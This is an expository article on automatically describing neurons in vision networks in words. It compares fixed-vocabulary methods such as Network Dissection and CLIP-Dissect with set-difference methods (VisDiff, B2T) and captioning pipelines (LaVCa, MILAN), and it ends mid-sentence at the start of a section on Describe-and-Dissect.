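# Explaining neurons with descriptions generated from their highly activating images, and how the choice of images shapes the result

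## What it means to explain a neuron in words

A neural network that processes images consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron outputs a number for every image the network takes in. For many neurons, this number is high when the image contains something recognisable, such as a dog, stripes or the colour green. Neuron labelling means describing that thing in words. People can write good descriptions by hand, looking through images for one neuron at a time, but a single layer may hold two thousand neurons, so most current work uses a program to choose or write the labels.

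The labels have practical uses. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) used them to find neurons that still responded to human faces in networks trained on images with the faces blurred. The paper also used the labels to find neurons that responded to printed text, and deleting those neurons made an image classifier more robust.

### From an image to a single number

In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a neuron multiplies three inputs, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, by its learned weights, 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and adds the results to get 0.666. It then applies a function that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its output, called its activation, is 0.666.

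In a convolutional network, the kind most labelling studies examine, a neuron is a filter that slides across the image (or the previous layer's output) and computes a sum like this at every position. The result is a grid of numbers called the feature map, with high values where the input matches the filter. Some researchers call the whole filter a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in the grid, but people who label neurons usually mean the channel.

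Ranking images by how strongly they activate a neuron requires a single number for each image. The usual solution is to average the neuron's feature map over all its positions, as Oikarinen and Weng (2022) do in *CLIP-Dissect*. Averaging loses spatial information, so a strong response to a small object can look the same as a faint response to the whole scene. For example, a 7 by 7 map with 49 in one corner and zeros everywhere else averages to 1, as does a map filled with ones. Oikarinen and Weng consider this loss the main limitation of their method and say it makes simple local patterns harder to label.

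The probing dataset is the set of images that a researcher runs through the network to record these numbers. The images need no labels. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) used part of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, together with a second image collection. The researcher then sorts the probing images by activation and keeps the few with the highest activations, which form the activating set. Nearly everything that follows uses this set in place of the neuron. It can be very small. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, for example, used sets of 15 images.

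Suppose a neuron responds to cartons, an example from *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026). People often photograph cats sitting in cartons, and if the probing dataset has many such photographs, the neuron's activating set will be full of cats. The neuron would respond just as well to an empty carton, but nobody can tell this from the top images.

Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated things, so their activating sets are messier. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cellphones and rulers. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept becomes a direction in the space of a layer's activations, spread over many neurons. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) calls such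 a direction a "feature".

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It takes the vector $v$ of a layer's activations, computes a new and usually longer vector $\phi(v)$, and rebuilds $v$ from it. Training minimises

$$\text{(error in rebuilding } v) + \lambda \times \text{(penalty on active entries of } \phi(v)),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. (Some versions drop the penalty and simply cap the number of active entries.) With only a few entries active for any image, each one tends to settle on a narrower subject. An entry of $\phi(v)$ gives one number per image, just as a neuron does, so one can sort images by it and label it in the same way.

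### Models that connect images and text

Automatic labelling uses existing models to connect images with words, most commonly CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and both output vectors in the same space. Training moves each image's vector closer to the vector of its own text and further from the vectors of other images' texts. The trained model can then be used to compute how similar any image is to any phrase. For example, the vector of a photograph of a cat in a carton should be close to the vectors of "cat" and "carton". CLIP does not generate phrases, so someone has to supply them.

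A captioning model such as BLIP, which Bai and colleagues use, takes one image and outputs a sentence about it. An ordinary language model cannot take images as input, but it can summarise what a set of captions have in common.

Multimodal language models combine the two jobs. In LLaVA, a well-known example, an image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, another step converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them along with the written question. Such a model can also answer a question about many pictures at once if they are arranged in a grid. Bouanani and colleagues use three-by-three grids.

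### Choosing a label from a list

Before these models could write usable labels, researchers wrote a list of candidate words, called a fixed vocabulary, and had a program find the best match for each neuron.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built theirs from labelled images. Their dataset, Broden, combines several existing collections in which people had marked what each region shows, down to the pixel for most labels. Its 1,197 labels cover objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

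Network Dissection treats each neuron as if its job were to outline one of these labels. It uses the full feature map, before any averaging. For each neuron $k$ it finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the neuron's values exceed, counted over all positions in all images. It then enlarges every feature map to the size of the labelled image and marks the region above the threshold. Call that region $M_k$, and the region that people marked with label $c$ $L_c$. The score is the overlap of the two, divided by the area they cover together:

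$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

The sums run over the images in the dataset. The neuron gets the label with the highest score, provided the score is above 0.04. This is a low threshold. If the neuron's region and the labelled region have 100 pixels each and share only 10, the score is 10/190, or about 0.05, which is still above it.

Bau and colleagues had human raters check the labels for an older network, AlexNet, trained to recognise places. The check covered only neurons that people could interpret. In the fifth and last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attributed the poor first-layer result to the list, because Broden's colours and textures matched only a minority of the neurons there well.

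Adding a concept to Broden means paying people to outline it in many images. CLIP-Dissect, the method of Oikarinen and Weng, removes that cost. The list is now just a text file, by default the 20,000 most common English words, and the probing images need no labels. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the CLIP similarity between every probing image and every word on the list.
2. Run the same images through the network under study and record each neuron's average activation.
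3. For each neuron, pick the word whose CLIP scores best match the neuron's activations.

Much depends on what "best match" means. A plain cosine similarity between the two columns of numbers works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to all the images that the neuron barely responds to. When Oikarinen and Weng tried it on output neurons, whose correct label is known because each stands for one class, it found the right class name only 10% of the time on average. Their preferred score reached 77%. For a word $t$ and a neuron $k$ it is

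$$\sum_x \log\big(1 + w_k(x)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\big) - \lambda \log p(t).$$

Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to word $t$ for image $x$, out of all the words on the list. The weight $w_k(x)$ falls from 0.998 for the neuron's top image to 0.97 for its hundredth, and is zero for the rest. An image with zero weight contributes $\log 1 = 0$. So the first term rewards words that fit all of the top hundred images, and the second penalizes words that would fit the top images of any neuron in the layer.

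The label CLIP-Dissect gives a neuron therefore also depends on the images that most activate it. If nearly all of the hundred images that most activate the carton neuron show cats, and CLIP recognises the cat more readily than the box, the method can choose "cat" even when "carton" is on the list of candidate labels. Oikarinen and Weng report mistakes of this sort, with "zebra" given to a neuron that was probably detecting stripes and "underwater" to one that was closer to blue.

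### When the right word is not on the list

Without "carton" and "box" on the list, CLIP-Dissect would still label the carton neuron, perhaps as "cat" or "packaging", because it picks the highest-scoring word, however low the score. Readers can't tell from the label alone that no word on the list fit well. Network Dissection is a little safer because it leaves a neuron unlabelled if it overlaps poorly with everything in Broden, but then we learn nothing about that neuron.

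*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts from the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and has a language model propose further labels. It scores each label by generating pictures of it and measuring how strongly the neuron responds. For one neuron, the starting list offered "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the language model eventually proposed "weightlifting", which scored higher than either. "Pool table" plausibly came up because a weight bench is also a flat surface on legs, but it would mislead a reader as a description of the neuron.

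Zaigrajew and colleagues found that a label from the language model beat the starting list for 25% of neurons, on average across the networks they tested. For the rest, a class name from the list was still the best label, but it was compared with only the ten or so alternatives that the language model could propose. This is a fairly good result for a fixed vocabulary, though the list was unusually good because some of these networks had learned to recognise exactly the classes on it.

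Oikarinen and Weng measured the effect of the word list more directly. They kept the output neurons and probing images the same, changed only the list, and compared each label with the true class name on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in meaning. The average was 0.42 with 3,000 common words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 when the list included the class names themselves. So the method nearly always finds the right label when it is on the list. For a neuron in the middle of a network, nobody can make sure the list contains the right label, because nobody knows it beforehand.

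One could leave neurons unlabeled when their best score is low. Oikarinen and Weng tried such a cutoff, and about 70% of the neurons in one network and 78% in another passed it. The labels above the cutoff were better on average, but about half of the labels below it also matched their images, so the cutoff discards many good labels.

A longer list helps only up to a point. Some neurons respond to things that take a phrase to describe. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* has one for splashes of water, which had no clear equivalent in the vocabularies of the time, and another that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. Nobody can list every such phrase in advance. (Many papers call CLIP-Dissect "open-vocabulary" because the user can swap the list for another. The list still has to exist before anyone looks at the neuron.)

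Instead of choosing a label from the list, a model can write one based on the activating images or captions of them. Bai and colleagues use this approach, partly because single words describe neurons in the middle layers poorly. A generated description can be as specific as the images require, and it can include a word like "carton" even if no list contains it.

The list did have the advantage that it could contain things the images do not show. When Oikarinen and Weng used a probing dataset with no birds in it, CLIP-Dissect still named the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. In two cases it identified the right kind of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, where a captioner would have described the dolphins and dinosaurs.

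A model that writes its own label depends much more heavily on the images it receives, because it usually has no access to the neuron and sees only a handful of selected pictures. Given nine photographs of cats in cartons, it might write "cat", "carton" or "cat in a carton". All three labels fit every photograph, so even a better captioner could not tell which is right. That depends on how the neuron responds to an empty carton or to a cat on a sofa, and the set includes neither.

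## Describing how two sets of images differ: Dunlap et al. and Kim et al.

We can choose between "cat", "carton" and "cat in a carton" by comparing the images with a second set. If the second set shows cats on sofas and in gardens, "cat" fits both sets equally well, and "carton" distinguishes them.

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, automated this kind of comparison with VisDiff, which describes how any two sets of images differ. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, built a similar method, B2T (Bias-to-Text), to find out what the images that a classifier gets wrong have in common. Neither team designed its method for neurons, but either method could label a neuron if the neuron's activating set replaced one of the two sets.

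Both methods caption the images, extract candidate descriptions from the captions, and use CLIP to find the ones that fit one set better than the other. Dunlap and colleagues call the part that suggests candidates the proposer and the part that scores them the ranker. They needed both parts because no model of the time could reliably reason over thousands of images at once, but CLIP can quickly score that many against a proposed phrase.

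### How VisDiff finds a difference

VisDiff takes two sets of images, $\mathcal{D}_A$ and $\mathcal{D}_B$, and looks for a description that is true more often of the images in $\mathcal{D}_A$ than of those in $\mathcal{D}_B$. In one example, $\mathcal{D}_A$ holds dining-table photographs from ImageNetV2, a newer collection modelled on ImageNet, and $\mathcal{D}_B$ holds dining-table photographs from ImageNet itself. "Birthday party" is a valid difference between the two, but "people posing for a picture" separates them better, so it should rank higher.

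The method has six steps:

1. Draw 20 images at random from each set.
2. Caption all 40 with BLIP-2, a successor to the BLIP captioner.
3. Give GPT-4 the captions, marked "Group A" or "Group B", and ask for ten concepts that are more likely to be true of Group A.
4. Do this three times with new draws and pool the answers, which gives up to 30 candidates.
5. Compute the CLIP similarity between every candidate and every image in the two full sets.
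6. Drop each candidate whose similarities do not differ significantly between the sets (a t-test at the 0.05 level), and sort the rest by score.

The prompt in step 3 includes examples of bad answers with corrections. One correction shortens "various nature environments like lakes, forests, and mountains" to "nature". The corrections keep the candidates in a form that CLIP can score, but they also favour general words, which somebody labelling a neuron may not want.

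Let $v(x,y)$ be a number for how well image $x$ fits candidate $y$. The candidate's score is the average of these numbers over the first set minus their average over the second:

$$s_y = \underset{x \in \mathcal{D}_A}{\text{average}}\; v(x,y) \;-\; \underset{x \in \mathcal{D}_B}{\text{average}}\; v(x,y)$$

Suppose $v$ is 1 for "fits" and 0 for "does not fit". A description that fits 70% of the images in $\mathcal{D}_A$ and 20% of those in $\mathcal{D}_B$ then scores 0.5.

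For CLIP similarities, which are graded, Dunlap and colleagues use the AUC instead of the difference. The AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn image from $\mathcal{D}_A$ has a higher similarity to the description than a randomly drawn image from $\mathcal{D}_B$, so an AUC of 0.5 means the description does not separate the sets. Choosing one measure over the other has only a small effect.

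The use of CLIP as the ranker matters much more. Dunlap and colleagues also tried two other rankers. One asked the multimodal model LLaVA a yes-or-no question about each image, and the other asked a language model the same question, given only the image's caption. On the hardest part of their benchmark, the top-ranked description was right 61% of the time with CLIP, 38% with LLaVA and 31% with the captions. They attribute this to CLIP's graded scores, since a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a perfect example from a doubtful one. CLIP also needs far less computation because it encodes each image once, whereas checking 30 candidates against 1,000 images with LLaVA takes 30,000 separate questions.

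### How often VisDiff is right

To measure accuracy, Dunlap and colleagues built VisDiffBench, a benchmark of 187 pairs of image sets whose differences they already knew. For 150 of the pairs, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that differ in one respect, and an image search supplied 100 pictures for each sentence. These pairs range from easy (dogs and cats playing in a park) to medium (SUVs and sedans on a road) to hard (people practising yoga and people meditating, both in the mountains). The other 37 pairs compare ordinary ImageNet photographs with altered versions, such as sketches, embroidery or scenes in fog.

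GPT-4 also graded the descriptions, giving 1 for matching the known difference, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. Its grades correlated at 0.80 with the average of four human graders. Top-1 accuracy is the average grade of the highest-ranked description, while top-5 accuracy uses the best grade among the first five. Because partial matches earn half marks, an accuracy of 61% does not mean that VisDiff fully solved 61% of the pairs.

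VisDiff's top-1 accuracy was 88% on the easy pairs, 75% on the medium ones and 61% on the hard ones. Its top-5 accuracy was 99%, 86% and 80%, respectively. On one hard pair, it correctly distinguished men wearing Rolex watches from men wearing Omega watches. Human annotators also looked at the sets and wrote down the differences they saw. Their descriptions included the benchmark's answer 76% of the time, averaged over all 187 pairs.

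These results use a caption-based proposer, but Dunlap and colleagues also tried two other kinds. One shows a multimodal language model, either LLaVA-1.5 or GPT-4V, the 40 images in a single grid of four rows and ten columns. The other averages the image vectors within each set, subtracts one average from the other, and uses BLIP-2 to turn the result into words. The table gives top-1 and top-5 accuracy in per cent, with CLIP as the ranker throughout.

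| Proposer | Altered ImageNet (37 pairs) | Easy (50) | Medium (50) | Hard (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (BLIP-2 and GPT-4) | 78 / 96 | 88 / 99 | 75 / 86 | 61 / 80 |
| Image grid (GPT-4V) | 86 / 92 | 95 / 100 | 75 / 87 | 57 / 74 |
| Image grid (LLaVA-1.5) | 27 / 39 | 71 / 81 | 39 / 49 | 28 / 43 |
| Subtracted vectors (BLIP-2) | 68 / 85 | 48 / 69 | 13 / 33 | 12 / 23 |

Dunlap and colleagues write that captions beat the alternatives by a large margin on every part of the benchmark. Their table supports this for LLaVA and nearly supports it for subtraction, which works when one set has something extra (sketches minus photographs leaves "sketch") but not for cats minus dogs. It does not support the claim for GPT-4V, which did better than captions on the easy pairs and equally well, in top-1 accuracy, on the medium ones. Weighted by the number of pairs in each column, GPT-4V leads in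 top-1 accuracy, by about 78% to 75%, and captions lead in top-5 accuracy, by about 90% to 88%. On the hard pairs, captions lead by four points in top-1 accuracy, which is two pairs out of 50. In the table's caption, Dunlap and colleagues make a more modest case for captions, saying that this method did best on the hard pairs and cost less than GPT-4V.

So captioning reduces accuracy surprisingly little, given how much it omits. BLIP-2's captions average 41 characters, and GPT-4 gets no other information about the images. VisDiff failed to distinguish cupcakes with buttercream from cupcakes with fondant because the captions were too generic. LLaVA's captions were much longer, averaging 391 characters, but they did not help overall, and top-1 accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 51%. GPT-4 also sometimes described the captions instead of the images, with candidates such as "repetition of 'bonsai'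 in the caption".

On the hard pairs, the candidates scored 54% and 68% in the order GPT-4 listed them, and 61% and 80% after the ranker reordered them. The proposer therefore accounts for most of the score, and the ranker mainly moves up good candidates that GPT-4 had listed too low.

A benchmark of this kind is easier than most real uses because each pair has one intended difference that somebody had already put into a sentence. Outside the benchmark, the answer may be something nobody thought to look for. When Dunlap and colleagues compared all of ImageNetV2 with all of ImageNet, the top description was "photos taken from Instagram", a phrase unlikely to be on anyone's list of candidate labels. They think it came up because some ImageNetV2 photographs were uploaded later, when Instagram was growing fast.

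### How B2T explains a classifier's mistakes

Dunlap and colleagues also used VisDiff to compare images that two ImageNet classifiers both got wrong with correctly classified images. One of the two top descriptions was "people interacting with objects". They then used an object detector to find images with people, and both classifiers were about three percentage points less accurate on those.

Kim and colleagues built B2T for this purpose. It works on one class at a time. Take Waterbirds, a set of pictures that show water birds or land birds in front of either water or land. Classifiers trained on it tend to rely on the background, so they often call a water bird in a forest a land bird. To find this out from the mistakes alone, B2T goes through three steps:

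1. Caption the images of water birds that the classifier got wrong, using a small and fast captioner called ClipCap.
2. Extract up to 20 keywords from the captions with YAKE, a program that picks out key words and phrases of up to three words from the statistics of a text.
3. Use CLIP to compare each keyword with the misclassified images and with the correctly classified ones.

The score of a keyword $a$ is

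$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, \mathcal{D}_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, \mathcal{D}_{\text{correct}}),$$

where $\text{sim}(a, \mathcal{D})$ is the average cosine similarity between the vector of the keyword and the vectors of the images in $\mathcal{D}$. This is the same formula as $s_y$, with CLIP similarity as $v$. Dunlap and colleagues tested this version too, and on their hard pairs it did almost as well as the AUC (60% against 61% in top-1 accuracy).

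Here is an example with invented numbers. Three misclassified images of water birds have similarities of 0.25, 0.23 and 0.21 to the word "bamboo". Three correctly classified ones have similarities of 0.22, 0.19 and 0.16. The score is the difference between the two averages, 0.23 and 0.19, which is 0.04. For the AUC, we compare each misclassified image with each correctly classified one. The misclassified image has the higher similarity in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

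The word "bird" has similarities of 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25 with the misclassified images and 0.28, 0.26 and 0.24 with the correctly classified ones. Every image is more similar to "bird" than to "bamboo", but both sets average 0.26 for "bird", so its score is zero. Its AUC is 0.5. A method that used only the misclassified images would rank "bird" above "bamboo".

One extreme image can change the difference in averages without changing the AUC, which depends only on the order of the images. If the 0.25 for "bamboo" were 0.40, the difference in averages would rise from 0.04 to 0.09, but the AUC would stay at 0.89. When VisDiff compared a set of flying birds with a set of aeroplanes, it ranked "images of seagulls in flight" above the more accurate "birds in flight". Dunlap and colleagues attributed this to outliers in the similarity scores, but that explanation is doubtful because an outlier should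 hardly change an AUC. Perhaps CLIP places "seagulls" further from aeroplanes than it places "birds".

### What the B2T scores show

For the water birds, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "bird" close to zero. (Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the difference between two averages cannot exceed 2. Kim and colleagues must have rescaled their scores, probably by a factor of 100.) They then checked whether high-scoring keywords mark images that the classifier finds hard. For each keyword, they ranked the images by similarity to it and measured how well the ranking predicted a correct answer, using AUC. "Bamboo" got 0.29, well below chance, so the more a picture resembled bamboo, the more likely the classifier was to get it wrong. Across the keywords, the AUC and the score had a correlation of −0.95.

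That figure is less impressive than it looks, because both quantities compare the same CLIP similarities between the same two groups of images, one as a difference in averages and the other as an AUC. A close match was almost guaranteed. An appendix to the paper gives the classifier's accuracy on each keyword's subgroup as a percentage, and the scores match these accuracies much less closely. "Forest" has a score of 2.12 and "bird" has −0.36, yet their accuracies are nearly the same, at 61.5% and 62.5%. Some of the percentages are probably based on only a few images, since two of the keywords have an accuracy of exactly zero.

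Kim and colleagues provide better evidence by using the keywords to improve classification. They first added them to the phrases that CLIP uses to classify birds, so that "a photo of a waterbird" became, for example, "a photo of a waterbird in the forest". Accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy rose from 50.3% to 61.7%. When they added keywords with negative scores instead, it fell to 45.4%. They also used the keywords to sort training images by background and retrained a classifier to do well on its worst group. Accuracy on that group rose from 62.6% to 90.7%, about the same as with the dataset's own background labels (89.9%). Neither change should have helped if "forest" and "ocean" were accidents of the captions.

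B2T also revealed associations that its developers hadn't known about. CLIP, used as a classifier, often misclassified ants in ImageNet as bees. The keywords for the ant class included "flower", with a score of 1.03, and the classifier's accuracy was 20.9% on the "flower" subgroup, compared with 30.0% on ants overall. Kim and colleagues conclude that the classifier associates flowers with bees more than with ants.

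The same list contains the keyword "bee", with a score of 0.99, for images that are supposed to show ants. ClipCap may have made the same mistake as the classifier, or the photographs may really show bees, since Kim and colleagues found real bees in ImageNet under the label "fly". We can't tell which from the keyword. CLIP was also both the classifier under study and the model that scored the keywords, so the classifications and the scores may share the same biases.

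The choice of captioner affected the details more than the main findings. All five captioners that Kim and colleagues tried produced "man" for misclassified blond people in celebrity portraits, and "forest" and "bamboo" for the water birds, but only ClipCap produced "rainforest". Captions were useless outside everyday photography. ClipCap described chest X-rays with phrases like "broken nose" and satellite pictures as a "city from the air".

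B2T is the simpler of the two methods, but that simplicity has drawbacks. It captions only the misclassified images, so YAKE can extract words like "bird" and "species" that suit the other set just as well, and the score has to filter them out. B2T can also return only words that appear in the captions. Given captions about jockeys, saddles and racetracks, GPT-4 could propose "horse racing", but YAKE could not unless one of the captions already used that phrase.

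### Using the two methods on a neuron

Nobody appears to have published a study that runs VisDiff or B2T on the neurons of an artificial network, so the method described below is an adaptation. It needs few changes because VisDiff takes any two sets of images, and B2T uses its classifier only to split images into two groups, which a neuron's activations can also do.

| | VisDiff | B2T | For a neuron |
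|---|---|---|---|
| Images to describe | $\mathcal{D}_A$ | Misclassified images of a class | Activating set |
| Images to compare with | $\mathcal{D}_B$ | Correctly classified images of that class | Weakly activating images |
| Source of candidates | GPT-4, from captions of both sets | YAKE, from captions of the misclassified images | Either |
| Score | AUC of CLIP similarity | Difference in average CLIP similarity | Either |

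In one application, Dunlap and colleagues used a collection of photographs that each have a score for how well people remember them, and compared the most memorable quarter with the least memorable quarter. The descriptions for the memorable images included "presence of humans", "close-up views" and "humorous settings", while landscapes and urban scenes were more forgettable. As a check, they classified other photographs from the collection as memorable or forgettable according to which of the top 50 descriptions were most similar by CLIP's measure, and 89.8% of the classifications were correct. The procedure would be the same with a neuron's activation in place of the memorability score.

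However, a neuron's activating set is usually much smaller than a quarter of a collection. A set of 15 images, for example, is smaller than the sample VisDiff draws in one round. Repeated draws would therefore return the same images each time, and the ranker would score each candidate on the images that had suggested it. An accidental feature of those 15 images would then look like a real one. The t-test gives limited protection because it applies to each candidate separately. With 30 candidates and a threshold of 0.05, one or two could pass by luck even if the neuron had no describable pattern.

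A larger activating set would solve this but would include weaker activations. One could take the top 200 images, draw 20 for the proposer and score the candidates on the other 180. When Dunlap and colleagues compared two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, they similarly proposed differences from pictures made with one collection of prompts and scored them on pictures made with another. "Vibrant colors" had an AUC of 0.72 on the original pictures and 0.70 on the new ones, and the other top descriptions also had similar scores on both. VisDiff also still works when a moderate share of images are in the wrong set, so a few weak activations should do little harm.

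Splitting the images into two groups also discards information. An image that barely made it into the activating set counts as much as the one with the highest activation, because the ranker doesn't use the activations themselves. A high AUC means that CLIP's scores for the description separate the two groups. If CLIP is bad at recognising what the neuron responds to, the right description will get a low score even when GPT-4 proposes it. Dunlap and colleagues found that CLIP is bad at recognising position, as in "a plant to the left of the couch", so a neuron for objects on the left of the picture would probably get a wrong label.

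Kim and colleagues also draw all of their B2T images from one class. Both groups show water birds, so the comparison removes "bird" automatically. Weakly activating images drawn at random from a probing dataset have no common subject. For the carton neuron, most of them would show neither a cat nor a carton, so "cat" would score nearly as well as "carton". Choosing weakly activating images that resemble the activating ones would restore the shared subject that B2T relies on.

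Both methods would be practical for a whole layer. Kim and colleagues needed about half an hour on one graphics card to caption 19,867 images, five seconds to extract keywords and 33 seconds to compute the CLIP scores. Captions and CLIP vectors of images do not depend on the neuron, so a researcher could compute them once for the probing dataset and reuse them for every neuron. VisDiff's GPT-4 calls, however, must be repeated for each neuron. At three calls per neuron, a layer of 2,000 neurons would need 6,000.

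Some methods for labelling features already include this kind of comparison. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on an image generator and had a multimodal language model label the features. The prompt contains reference images unrelated to the feature, followed by images that activate it to varying degrees. The model must describe, in at most 15 words, what is consistently present in the activating images but absent from the reference images. Some of the activating images appear again with the inactive regions masked out, so the model can see which part of the picture matters. VisDiff has GPT-4 make the same comparison between two sets of images, but from captions instead of the images themselves.

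### Keywords for a piece of the brain

Among published methods that work on single units, the closest to VisDiff comes from neuroscience. In *LaVCa*, Matsuyama, Nishimoto and Takagi (2025) wrote descriptions for voxels in the visual part of the human brain. A voxel is the smallest unit a brain scanner records, here a cube of tissue 1.8 millimetres wide. Like a neuron in a network, it yields one number for each image a person views.

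A person in a scanner can view only a limited number of pictures, about 10,000 in this case, so Matsuyama and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts a voxel's response to an image from the image's CLIP vector. They used it to estimate the response to 1.7 million other photographs and kept the 50 with the highest predictions. MiniCPM-V, a multimodal language model, captioned these images, and GPT-4o extracted keywords that the captions share, using a prompt modelled on Dunlap and colleagues'. CLIP was then used to remove keywords that did not fit the voxel, and another program turned the remaining ones (five, by default) into a sentence. One resulting sentence was "A food packaging features a smiling person and a cartoon character".

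LaVCa has no comparison set. It filters keywords by the similarity between each keyword's CLIP vector and the voxel's weights in the linear model. Those weights are fitted on images with weak responses as well as strong ones, so they hold some of the information a comparison set would provide. One could do the same for a neuron by fitting a linear model from CLIP vectors to its activations.

To test the descriptions, Matsuyama and colleagues predicted each voxel's response to new images from the similarity between the voxel's description and the image's caption. They then correlated the predictions with the measured responses. For the 5,000 voxels that the linear model fitted best in each of four people, the average correlation was between 0.22 and 0.31. An earlier method, BrainSCUBA, which the team had to rebuild because its code was not yet available, reached 0.18 to 0.26. Descriptions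 shuffled between voxels scored below 0.07. The new descriptions clearly carry information about their voxels, though they leave most of the variation in the responses unexplained. Some of the unexplained variation is scanner noise, which does not affect measurements of neurons in an artificial network.

The number of images mattered a little. The correlation for one person was 0.294 with five images, 0.306 with 50, and 0.301 with 100. The team suggests that five keywords are too few to cover what 100 images have in common.

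How the images are selected may matter more. In a control experiment, the team skipped the linear model and used the images with the strongest measured responses. The correlation fell from 0.218 to 0.094 for one person and from 0.306 to 0.276 for another. The control also dropped the model's weights from the later steps and used ready-made captions, so the choice of images explains only part of the loss.

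### What newer models have replaced

The proposer has changed most since VisDiff and B2T, but better models in the same roles seem to bring only small gains. LaVCa uses MiniCPM-V where VisDiff had BLIP-2, and GPT-4o where it had GPT-4. Matsuyama and colleagues tested the effect of such changes by substituting older or smaller models. The correlation fell by 0.002 to 0.004 with the original BLIP as captioner, and by 0.004 to 0.008 with Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, in place of GPT-4o. Even using a simple parser that pulls words out of the captions lowered it by at most 0.013. Dunlap and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 did nearly as well as GPT-4 on their hard pairs, with top-1 accuracy of 60% against 61%.

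A larger change is that captions are no longer necessary. Dunlap and colleagues attributed GPT-4V's weaker results on the hard pairs to the grid, which combines 40 images into one and loses their details. Bai and colleagues still summarised captions, whereas *One-Step is Enough* gives the multimodal model the images directly. This avoids failures like the cupcake example, where the difference was visible in the images but missing from the captions.

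Multimodal models are also used to check explanations. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), GPT-5.6-Terra is given an explanation of a sparse autoencoder feature and two images, and predicts which image activates the feature more. The explanation can be text or a set of example images, and one version shows the lowest-activating images next to the highest-activating ones. The setup resembles the yes-or-no ranker that did poorly in VisDiff, but comparing two images directly does not require a graded score for each.

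CLIP has been harder to improve on. Matsuyama and colleagues tried getting their image vectors from two newer models of the same type, SigLIP2 and FG-CLIP. FG-CLIP was about as good as CLIP, and SigLIP2 was slightly worse.

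## Captioning and summarising a neuron's top images

Unlike VisDiff and B2T, the best-known pipelines for neurons use only the activating images and describe what they have in common. These pipelines differ in how they choose and crop the images, and in whether the model that writes the label receives the images or only their captions.

### MILAN

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* introduced MILAN, probably the first method to generate free-form descriptions of single neurons. Newer methods have surpassed it but still use much of its setup.

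MILAN starts from 15 images that strongly activate the neuron. Each image has a mask marking the positions where the neuron's activation is in the top 1% of its values. MILAN then produces a phrase, which can be as specific as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects".

Existing caption collections describe whole scenes, one picture at a time, so they were no use for training such a system. The team behind MILAN instead paid people to look at the image sets of 20,000 neurons from seven networks and write down what the marked regions shared. Three people described each neuron, and the team trained two models on the resulting 60,000 descriptions. A captioner estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would write description $d$ for the image set $E$. A small language model, which does not take the images as input, estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write $d$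 regardless of the neuron.

An ordinary captioner would output the description with the highest $p(d \mid E)$. That favours generic phrases, which are likely for almost any set of images. MILAN instead looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{pmi}(d; E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

This is the logarithm of $p(d \mid E)/p(d)$ and measures how much more likely the description becomes once we know the images. A generic phrase already has a high $p(d)$, so knowing the images makes it only slightly more likely.

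Suppose, with invented numbers, that the captioner gives "cats" a probability of 0.10 for the carton neuron and "cats in boxes" 0.04, so on its own it would output "cats". But people write "cats" for one neuron in 100 and "cats in boxes" for one in 100,000. The images make "cats" 10 times more likely and "cats in boxes" 4,000 times more likely, so MILAN selects the longer phrase.

The full subtraction produced broken English because it also penalises common words like "the". In practice, MILAN greatly weakens the penalty by multiplying $\log p(d)$ by 0.2, and it only considers 50 descriptions that the captioner already rates as likely. A description that is 1,000 times rarer than its rival can still win, but only if the captioner rates it at least about a quarter as likely as the rival for these images ($1{,}000^{0.2} \approx 4$), a condition that "cats in boxes" narrowly meets.

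The subtraction brought descriptions closer to human ones than plain captioning did on all four networks tested, with gains of 0.01 to 0.08 on BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. However, it favours rare phrases whether or not they are accurate. If the captioner assigns "cat" and "carton" equal probability, MILAN will choose whichever word people use less often to describe neurons, even if the neuron does respond to cats.

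MILAN's captioner, trained on 20,000 neurons, also struggles with concepts those neurons did not cover. It called brass instruments noodle dishes, resorted to phrases like "similar color patterns", and sometimes described the surroundings instead of the marked region. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) ran MILAN on 512 neurons of a CLIP image encoder, and MILAN labelled 168 of them "text".

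### Describe-and-Dissect

Bai and colleagues avoided training anything by chaining together models that already existed. Their pipeline, Describe-and-Dissect, has four steps:

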